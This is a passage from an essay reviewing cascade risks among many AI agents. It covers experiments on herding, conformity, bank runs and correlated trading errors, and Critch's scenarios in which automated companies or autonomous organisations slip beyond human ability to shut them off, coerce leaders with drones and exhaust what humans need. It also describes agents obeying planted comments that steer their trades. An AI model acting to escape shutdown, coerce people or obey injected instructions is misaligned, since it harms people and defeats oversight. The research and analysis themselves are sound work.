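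Hammond and colleagues likewise expect agents to move into energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. These are forecasts, but agents are already gaining access to money. Reid and colleagues report that in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators wary, so agents would probably need a long record in safer work before anyone let them run a power station. Engineers can also give each agent only the permissions its task requires. But the sepsis case is only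 partly reassuring, because hospitals were already using the program when researchers found how poorly it worked.

People who are careful about giving agents critical jobs may also overlook services that depend on agents indirectly. In the Schneier on Security story, ambulances get stuck because the cars around them depend on cloud servers that agents manage, though nobody put an agent in charge of ambulances. A regulator who checked only ambulance services would find nothing wrong.

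### Harm that nobody can undo

Reid and colleagues defend a limited version of this step. When an agent commits its owner to a deal with another organisation, the owner cannot reverse the deal alone. The seller may already have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors, and the owner has to negotiate or go to court for any remedy. This makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct, but money can compensate for most of them, unlike a leak of private data.

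The Schneier on Security story also ends with a partial recovery. People have died, but order returns within days. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy advice on resilience. Because nobody can foresee every failure, they argue, societies should prepare to absorb failures and recover from them. Countries have already recovered from blackouts, bank runs and the flash crash. But recovery often depends on help from somewhere that still works. Engineers can restart a dead power grid with electricity from a neighbouring one, but restarting it would be much harder if both had failed.

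### Critch's production web and flash economy

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the fullest argument that the harm could be permanent. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. Each involves a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to continue no matter who carries out each part of it. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. He thinks competition between companies to produce more could work the same way, so that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it.

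In the production web scenario, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to argue in court that the companies are doing any harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

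Critch varies the details of his scenario to show that they hardly affect the outcome. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. The companies then move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax theirs or fall behind. The only timing he gives is the few years it takes to replace the workers.

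The flash economy scenario moves faster. On day 1, a fictional company releases a digital currency and software for automated bargaining, which developers use to build organisations that run themselves. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they do business with almost every major company. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the changes look like good news. During the rest of the first year, people begin to receive free houses and food.

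Early in the second year the organisations arrange worldwide nuclear disarmament, sending armed drones to pressure some leaders into complying. They then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. At fivefold growth per day, one factory would become nearly ten million in ten days. In Critch's scenario this phase lasts for months, so a shortage of materials would presumably slow it. As in the slower versions, people eventually die because the things they need to live run out.

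Even the flash economy therefore takes more than a year. In these stories, people die because they lose the ability to switch the companies off and then slowly lose what they need to survive. The stories better support the claim that a disaster could be permanent without anyone intending it than the claim that it could happen in minutes or days.

Critch's flash war could be much quicker, though he does not say how long it takes. Two countries build systems that watch for an attack and respond with all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but their approval is no protection against a false alarm because they have orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. The weapons make this war irreversible. But it needs only one malfunction and a policy of total retaliation, so it would not require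 large numbers of agents reacting to one another.

Critics have asked why the companies in the production web would behave as they do if their AI systems did what their owners wanted. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders would warn them that the water was running out and work as hard to secure water as to build factories. If it did not, its goals would be flawed, and the story would no longer be about well-behaved agents producing a disaster together.

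Defenders of the story reply that the owners might have told the software to stop consulting them because consultation slowed the company down. Each owner would prefer every company to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Critics answer that keeping people alive would cost a very rich economy almost nothing, so competition would not force companies to stop doing it. Defenders think that companies that ignored human needs could still gain a decisive lead early on. The disagreement is largely about the size of that early advantage, which nobody can measure because such an economy does not yet exist.

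### How likely such a disaster is

Numerical estimates are hard to find. Critch takes no position on how fast his stories could happen, and claims only that at least a few such processes could threaten humanity's existence. Darius and colleagues define risk by probability and impact, but they use scenarios to identify and classify risks, which does not require estimating how likely each one is. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh likelihood and severity for its own agents.

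A late 2025 essay on Schneier on Security gives a commercial explanation for the lack of attention to cascades. Consultancies and cloud companies publish most reports on agent risks, and focus on attacks and rogue agents because organisations will pay for protection against those. Preventing a cascade that harms everyone is a job for governments, which had barely begun to discuss it publicly when the essay appeared.

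Multiplying guessed probabilities for the five steps does not help much. If one person gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, and another gives each 30 percent, the first gets a 33 percent chance of disaster and the second gets 0.2 percent. Such guesses also mean little until someone specifies which agents, which market and what period the steps cover.

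## Experiments on herding and on errors passed between agents

Laboratory experiments can supply some of the numbers that the theory lacks. Researchers can run hundreds of agents, show them one another's choices and measure whether one option's small early lead grows or fades. Many of these experiments use harmless material, such as songs, letters of the alphabet and political opinions, so they show more about how strongly agents influence one another than about how much damage agents could do.

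### Why sensible people copy one another

Two economics papers from 1992 explained how a crowd can go wrong even if everyone in it reasons well: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both models, people choose one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew.

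Suppose a thousand buyers choose in turn between two suppliers, one of which is better, and each buyer can see the earlier choices. Each also makes a private enquiry that identifies the better supplier 70 percent of the time, and follows it if the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced. If the first two buyers choose the same supplier, the third sensibly copies them whatever her own enquiry shows, because at most she has one piece of evidence against two. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing from her choice. He has the same two earlier pieces of evidence and copies too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

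If the first two buyers disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two choose as if they were first. A pair agrees on the better supplier with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and on the worse one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The buyers therefore settle on the worse supplier in about 16 percent of cases (0.09/(0.49 + 0.09)). If the thousand buyers had chosen independently, the majority would almost certainly have picked the better supplier.

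The cascade depends on so little evidence that a published test of the two suppliers could end it. Without outside information, the buyers in this example never correct themselves. Real people do not always give up their own judgement so readily, so they could correct themselves even then.

### Song charts made by agents

The best-known experiment on herding is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They put people into separate online markets that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In some markets, people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Showing these counts made the songs' success more unequal, and different songs became hits in different markets.

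Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, to reduce the risk that a model had learned in training which ones were popular, and presented only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents were very simple, with no tools and only two steps to complete.

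For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In each of the other 16 worlds, 720 agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these worlds had weak influence, and the eight with strong influence also listed the most recommended songs first. Each recommendation in these 16 worlds changed the counts that the next agent saw, which created a feedback loop. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

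To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, p, with its share in the independent world, q. They used a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all 48 songs:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

D is zero if the two sets of shares match. Under strong influence, it averaged 1.19 across the 13 models. With natural logarithms, D would reach that value if agents who had liked all 48 songs equally came to recommend only about 15 of them. The human figure was about a quarter as large, which would correspond to about 36 songs.

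All 13 models herded. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The multiple fell even though the agents' divergence rose by about 65 percent, which implies that the human figure rose nearly fourfold. Part of the human increase probably came from people's habit of picking whatever is at the top of a list, which most of the models hardly shared. Hashemi and colleagues therefore think the comparison under strong influence is more likely to understate the difference between people and agents than to overstate it, though they have not tested this directly.

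Chance also largely determined which songs became hits among the agents. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 points. Between independent groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.3 points.

The first 30 agents in each world largely determined the outcome. Under strong influence, in the worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and everyone else's was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with the songs' independent popularity was only 0.118. OpenAI's GPT-5 was far less extreme, with correlations of 0.889 and 0.815 respectively. Its divergence was close to the human level.

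### Whether the crowd corrects itself

An early accident does less harm if later choices undo it. To see whether they did, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the independent ranking. In the Music Lab data, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds, and under weak influence the average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773. Among the agents, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Each world ended after 720 agents, so longer runs might have shown some correction.

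People in Music Lab thus steered the charts back towards their own tastes without anyone noticing a problem or intervening. If a population of agents lacks this tendency, someone outside it has to detect the error and act, so how quickly people can respond matters much more.

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, and found a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged much less on average than the other eight. Most of the highest-scoring models were also reasoning models, so it is hard to tell whether ability or reasoning made the difference. Models with low susceptibility did not always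 self-correct.

Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication and rewards for agreement could increase herding. For example, an agent that can judge a lyric for itself may still defer to others when assessing a 300-page safety report.

The comparison with people is only a rough guide. People listened to real bands, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, had to assess exactly four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence experiment, people also saw a grid of songs rather than a list. Only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the difference comes from the agents.

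The agents in each population also all ran on the same model, so a mixture of models might herd less. None of the songs was objectively the best, and an agent recommending songs to others might reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what they like. The experiment therefore measures how far agents depart from independent taste rather than error.

### Opinions that stay locked in

The song experiment shows that early leads can grow, but it does not estimate the gain. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers ran groups of 50 agents, all using the same model, and gave them pairs of opposing opinions such as "cats" and "dogs" or "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory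 of earlier steps, including its own last answer.

Let m be the lead of opinion A over opinion B as a fraction of the group, so that m is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results fitted one formula for the probability that an agent chooses A:

P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh turns any number into a number between −1 and 1. Here h is the agent's own preference, and β is how strongly the agent follows the majority.

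When the group is almost evenly split and the agents have no preference, β is the gain, so an average lead of m among the agents who have already answered produces a lead of about β × m among those who answer next. If the group splits 55 to 45, a lead of 10 points, and β is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 8 points after everyone answers again and to about 6 after another round. With a β of 1.5, it grows to about 15 points and then 22.

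A strong enough pull towards the majority can trap a group in an opinion that its members would not choose by themselves. With illustrative values of β = 2 and a preference for A of h = 0.25, the formula gives an agent about a 73 percent chance of picking A when the others are evenly split. If 90 percent of the group supports B, the next agent has a 90 percent chance of picking B too, so the majority for B sustains itself even though every agent leans towards A.

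De Marzo and colleagues found this kind of trap possible for more than 60 percent of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a Gemini model and about 30 percent with a ChatGPT model. They then started groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula separated the pairs where the group stayed there from those where it recovered. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

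They call the trapped state "collective misalignment". The term covers any case in which a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, even if the result is as harmless as a preference for dogs. It does not imply that the agents did anything dangerous.

To test whether outsiders could push a group into such a state, the researchers added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one test with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and shifted their opinion from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones were removed. But even 225 stubborn agents could not permanently shift a group away from renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinions, a share of stubborn agents below 10 percent was enough.

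This resembles the overloaded server that stays down after demand returns to normal, because removing the original cause does not remove the loop that sustains the failure. However, the agents have no memory, so an operator could presumably restore their original opinions by asking each one again without the list. Deployed agents would be harder to reset if they had saved the group's conclusion in their notes or already acted on it.

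De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller models in three families and found that the larger ones tended to follow the majority more, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. This seems to contradict the song experiment. One possible explanation is that the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it. Another is that their agents saw only a list of other agents' opinions, whereas the agents in the song experiment could read lyrics. A model that is better at using information may follow the majority more closely when other agents' opinions are the only information it has.

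### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents sometimes have good reason to copy one another, such as when they need a common date format. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examines how groups of agents settle on such conventions. The researchers paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds but did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

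With no leader or central rule, all the agents in a group came to use the same letter. This happened within about 15 rounds with three of the four models and took longer with the oldest. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

Some letters won more often than others, even among agents that had shown no preference at first. In a version with two letters, M and Q, the agents' first choices were about even. But an agent that had tried M and then Q in two failed rounds chose M next 85 percent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Such differences gave M an advantage as the rounds went on. A company that tested each agent alone, with no history, would have seen no sign that the group would favour M.

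Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. The whole group switched to that letter only when the number of these committed agents exceeded a critical level, and otherwise it remained mixed. That level depended on the model and on which letter the agents were trying to replace. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of around 25 percent of the group.

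Critics objected that the models might be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the biases that appeared only in groups and the switches that committed minorities caused. Whatever the models had learned in training, groups of them behaved in ways that tests of single agents would have missed. The experiment is weaker evidence about disasters, because the agents' task was to agree on a letter and no letter was better than another.

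### What "17.2 times" measures

Agents can also pass on faulty work. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked without cross-checking, which seems to show how badly this can go. Kim and Liu (2026) announced the study in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, with 180 configurations, or combinations of model, team structure and task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the current version, has 260.

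The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and fixing software. The figure of 17.2 is for "independent" teams, in which several agents work separately and a program combines their results without comparing them. The figure is 4.4 for "centralised" teams, in which a lead agent checks the others' work.

Kim and colleagues estimated both numbers from the text that the agents produced while working. They define them as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so neither is a ratio of wrong answers. This measure is hard to interpret for independent teams, because their agents never communicate and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures among them elsewhere in the study. These teams also took only 58 percent more turns than single agents, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of total work either.

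The task failure rate is a simpler measure. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of their tasks and independent teams failed 63 percent, or 1.18 times as many. Even if the teams had failed every task, the ratio would have been only 1.9. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) supports this reading. Suppose each of n agents does one part of a job, each part fails independently with probability p, and the job fails if any part does. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p. A team of four can therefore fail at most four times as often as one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four members.

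Small error rates can add up. If ten agents each handle one step of a job and each makes an uncorrected mistake 5 percent of the time, about 40 percent of jobs will contain a mistake. A checker that catches three-quarters of the mistakes would reduce this to about 12 percent. If the checker runs on the same model as the workers, it may miss the same mistakes, because its errors are correlated with theirs. This is not a feedback loop, because each mistake passes along the line once and cannot grow by returning to the start.

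Kim and colleagues found some signs of errors spreading. In "hybrid" teams, which have a lead agent but also let the others exchange messages, rounding errors passed between agents. The rate of such numerical mistakes was 26.4 percent in hybrid teams, compared with between 20.9 and 24.1 percent for single agents and 18.3 percent in centralised teams. The lead agent also reduced cases in which an agent forgot information it needed. Overall, however, centralised teams completed 46.3 percent of tasks, almost exactly the same as single agents. A team's value depended much more on the task. Centralised teams did 81 percent better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time. Every kind of team did worse than single agents at planning how to make objects in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last.

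### False claims and the shape of the network

A false claim can spread widely if each agent that believes it repeats it to several others. Hashemi and colleagues describe work by Han and colleagues (2026), who gave seven agents a task involving misinformation. More densely connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree confidently on something false. Hashemi and colleagues also cite experiments by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in which wrong answers from other agents corrupted right answers more than right answers corrected wrong ones. If that holds more widely, an exchange between well-informed and misinformed agents could leave the group worse off.

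Instructions may spread between agents differently from false claims, because an agent may believe what it reads without acting on it, and an agent that repeats a mistaken fact may still refuse a harmful instruction because of its training. An instruction spreads only through agents that both accept it and pass it on, so only those agents count towards the branching ratio. The experiments on songs, opinions and letters did not measure how often this happens.

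In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, all messages passed through a lead agent, which could stop a mistake before it reached the rest. But a lead agent that accepted a false claim could pass it to everyone at once. A lead agent is therefore a good checkpoint only if it is harder to mislead than the other agents.

### Information markets

Agents that look for information now use search results, reviews, summaries and rankings that other agents may have helped to produce. In the song experiment, an agent had to pick four titles from 48 before it could judge any lyrics, much as a search tool passes on a few documents from a larger collection. Agents cannot recommend an item that none of them has opened, however good it is.

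Assessing more options helps, but only partly. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents assess 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, meaning the agents' charts moved closer to their independent tastes. But the average difference between worlds fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points, so which songs became hits still depended heavily on chance.

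Such a ranking could settle quickly. If a new agent acted every two seconds, the first 30 would finish within a minute and all 720 within 24 minutes. By the time a person looked at the chart, the ranking might rest on hundreds of recommendations and appear well supported.

The number of recommendations would be misleading, for the same reason that the fourth buyer in the queue learned nothing from the third. An agent that finds ten summaries in agreement cannot easily tell whether their authors checked ten sources or copied one. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinion they see, regardless of how many supporters it really has. A small group that publishes a great deal can therefore have as much influence as a large one. Using several models may help less than hoped, because the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested tended to lean the same way on many issues.

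Events can prove factual claims wrong, a safeguard that songs lack. If a source forecasts rain for tomorrow and the day stays dry, agents that remember the error can trust that source less. The safeguard works only if the correction arrives before agents have done something harmful. Suppose a false report that a medicine is contaminated appears at the top of every search, leading agents at many pharmacies to cancel their orders within ten minutes. If the manufacturer needs three hours to disprove the report, the agents may correct their beliefs that afternoon, but the pharmacies could still run short for days. The harm would depend on how much stock they had and whether anyone had to approve the cancellations.

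## Experiments in simulated markets, negotiations and supply chains

Agents in a simulated market can change the conditions that other agents face as well as their opinions. For example, a depositor who withdraws money because others have done so weakens the bank, which gives the next depositor a better reason to leave. Copying a bad song recommendation has no comparable effect, since it doesn't make the song any worse.

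### Bank runs among fifteen agents

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) put language-model agents into three financial games, together called FRAIL. They did not tell any agent to cause trouble, and every venture would have succeeded if the participants had left their money in or pledged it promptly.

In the bank-run game, fifteen depositors each have about one unit in a bank and decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which are worth 1.131 each at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. A depositor who withdraws gets back what she put in, while one who stays to the end gets 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal or if its cash and remaining assets would no longer cover what it has promised.

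With these numbers, the bank can lose eight of its fifteen depositors and still pay the rest in full. A ninth withdrawal ruins it, because each early sale costs the bank more than it saves by having one fewer depositor to pay, and the remaining six get back about 0.82 units each. A depositor who stays gains 0.11 units if the bank survives and loses about 0.18 if it fails. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the bank has a better than 60 percent chance of surviving, so it is reasonable for her to leave when others are leaving.

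In the debt-rollover game, a borrower owes money to eight creditors. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each creditor can demand payment or extend the loan by a round. The borrower has little cash, and its assets start to mature only in round 4. In the crowdfunding game, fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14 units within nine rounds. Pledged money earns no interest while it waits, so investors are tempted to let others pledge first.

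Fu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3. One model played every role in each run, and each model played each game five times, for 35 runs per game. The bank failed in 27 of its 35 runs (77 percent), the borrower in 29 (83 percent) and the crowdfunding project in 8 (23 percent).

The first two figures do not prove a cascade, because some of the failures could have happened without a feedback loop. Agents stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the action at random, so small probabilities added up over the rounds. If every depositor stated 10 percent in each of the twelve rounds, about 11 of the 15 would withdraw, and the bank would fail even though no depositor had reacted to another.

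The change in withdrawals over the bank game is better evidence of a loop. The average probability of withdrawing rose towards 53 percent over the rounds, even though the agents most inclined to withdraw had presumably left early. The agents could see the previous round's withdrawals and the bank's shrinking reserves. Their instructions also reminded them that heavy withdrawals might indicate higher risk, which may have strengthened the response.

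In the debt game, the borrower had so little slack that its failure hardly required a cascade. If both creditors in the first pair demand payment, the borrower has to sell so many assets at 70 percent of their value that it can no longer cover its other debts, and the game ends in round 1. Of the 29 failures, 26 came before any asset had matured.

Crowdfunding failed less often than the other two games because an investor who waited left the project as viable as before. In the other games, each cautious act used up cash or assets that everyone relied on. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for five of the eight crowdfunding failures.

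Fu and colleagues chose settings that made failure possible but not certain, so the percentages don't estimate how often real banks would fail. The bank result does not depend on one exact setting, though. When they gave the bank more cash and better returns and reran the game with four of the models, it survived only 3 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20 with the same models under the original settings.

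### Binding promises

Fu and colleagues then let participants promise to keep their money in, or to pledge it, and had the software enforce the promises. In the first of three arrangements, the bank, borrower or founder could pay participants for their promises. In the second, it could ask for promises without paying. In the third, participants could form a coalition whose members saw how much the others had committed.

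| Failures in 35 runs | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt rollover | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Coalitions cut bank failures from 77 to 26 percent, and all nine of the remaining failures came from OpenAI's two models. Paying for promises helped less in the bank and debt games because banks and borrowers made few offers. Any payment they offered counted as a new debt and weakened them.

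The coalitions succeeded partly by limiting how much money could leave. A bank that can survive eight withdrawals is safe once seven of its fifteen deposits are locked in. Coalition members committed 6.35 units on average in the first round, nearly reaching that level before a run could start. Depositors outside the coalition were calmer too, and their probability of withdrawing stayed near 20 percent, so the promises seem to have also reduced the gain of the loop.

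Runs in which agents promised more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when they promised 10 percent or less. Some of this difference may be due to the models rather than the promises, since a model that commits readily may also be less prone to panic. The coalitions also gave their members fresher information than anyone had in the ordinary game, and Fu and colleagues have not tested the effects of the promises and the information separately.

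### Why risk need not fall as models improve

The bank's depositors reacted to one another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied correlated errors instead.

The researchers gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market, varying the price, its recent trend, its volatility and the views of analysts. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value and sells when it is above, so they calculated how much of each model's trading this gap explained. They then compared the unexplained part of the trading between models. It was more similar in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

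The leftover part of a trade is not always a mistake, since following a trend can be sensible. The result is also less certain than its statistics suggest, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. If the result holds, adding agents cannot reduce the variance of their average error below ρσ², the correlation between agents' errors times the variance of one agent's error. Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so averaging even a very large number of agents would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders.

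The risk need not fall as models improve, because their errors may also become more correlated. Suppose a new model halves the variance of each agent's error, σ², from 1 to 0.5, while the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because good models reason alike. A test of a single agent would show only the improvement, but the variance of the average error among a thousand agents would rise from about 0.20 to 0.25. Ross and colleagues found that correlation increases with capability, although they do not report how the product ρσ² changes from weaker models to stronger ones. Their results therefore make such a rise plausible but do not establish that it has happened.

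The researchers also simulated a market for 100 rounds, in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value when more language models took part, so acting alike helped. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of the value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction.

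The comments also instructed the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measures obedience as well as judgement. A model that treated the comments as rumours might have done much better. Still, all the agents read the same comments, so using models from different suppliers would have offered little protection.

Ross and colleagues sketch how something similar could happen in medical billing, but they did not test this in an experiment. Hospitals' agents would learn which wording gets a claim paid, insurers' agents would learn to refuse claims with that wording, and each side's improvements would push the other to adapt further. This would be a feedback loop, but it could run only as fast as hospitals file claims and insurers decide them.

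### Whether capable models herd less

The song-recommendation experiment found that more capable models copied one another less, while Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behave more alike. These findings are compatible because models can give the same answer without copying. Good students rarely copy from each other but often give the same answer, and they may give the same wrong one if their textbook contains an error. In the test with 64 market descriptions, no model saw another's answers.

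Nobody has established the net effect in a market where agents can both copy one another and independently make the same mistakes. Testing this would require running the same set of weak and strong models in one market where they can see each other's trades and in another where they can't.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve system economists Hansen and Lee, provides the best evidence against herding in finance. It repeats a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees all earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The price usually moves after each trade.

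Hansen and Lee tested four older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the two versions of the game that the professionals had also played, the models followed their own hints in 61 and 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the professionals. The models ignored their hints and instead traded with or against the crowd in at most 9 percent of decisions, and in those cases they always traded against it. The professionals did so with or against the crowd in roughly 20 percent of decisions.

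The models acted independently partly because they overlooked the information in other traders' decisions. In one run, after a series of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, an agent with a bad hint bought the asset. It reasoned that a bad hint leaves a 30 percent chance that the asset is worth 100, which makes it worth 30 on average, but it did not consider what the earlier sales implied about other traders' hints. In one version of the game, copying the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in over a third of decisions, and the models never did it. Agents that buy when others sell can steady a market, but these models would also keep buying an asset that was worthless.

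Two further tests make the result less reassuring. Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding is profitable, and the agents then herded in only some of those cases. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore bring back some of the herding. The researchers also replaced the neutral colours of the hints with red for good news and green for bad. The models then made very few rational decisions and erred together without copying one another, presumably because they had absorbed the usual meaning of the colours in training.

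Other experiments give conflicting results on whether AI traders produce bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices stayed near the asset's true value and seldom boomed and crashed, whether the traders used one model or several. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents expected past price movements to continue, as people often do, and acted on those expectations more consistently than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which uses markets of six agents over fifty periods, reports that behaviour varied widely between models, and suggests that earlier markets may have been calm because their agents were too similar. The results may also depend on how easily the agents can calculate the asset's value. Hansen and Lee note that the traders in the calm markets had all the information they needed to do this.

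Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a market crash caused by correlated errors and a deeper one caused by a feedback loop. They first recorded how three recent models managed a shareholding, and all three sold everything after a single fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made decisions the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. This crash didn't depend on the agents watching one another, because they had all read the same news.

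The other test used no headline. The market fell by 9.2 percent, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. When the researchers added 400 agents that sold when prices dropped, it fell by 17.3 percent. By the formula for repeated rounds, 1/(1 − g), that would correspond to an added gain of roughly 0.47, which nearly doubles the fall but is too small to keep the price falling indefinitely. Fixed limits outside the model, a kind of circuit breaker, removed both effects.

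### First offers, bargains and prices

Outside finance, agents more often choose between sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customers wanted particular dishes from Mexican restaurants or particular jobs from building contractors. Their agents searched for suitable businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

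When the search tool returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues concluded that agents took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

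When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers attribute this to some agents contacting businesses that suited the customer badly and then accepting the first offers they received. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be less quick to accept an offer.

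Neither the agents nor the businesses in this market learned from earlier sales, so one purchase did not affect the next and no effect could amplify. In a real market, sellers would notice that faster replies win orders and invest in speed, and buyers' agents would then make their purchases in less and less time. If many agents favor the first offer they receive, they could also send most of a city's dinner orders to whichever restaurant's server replies fastest.

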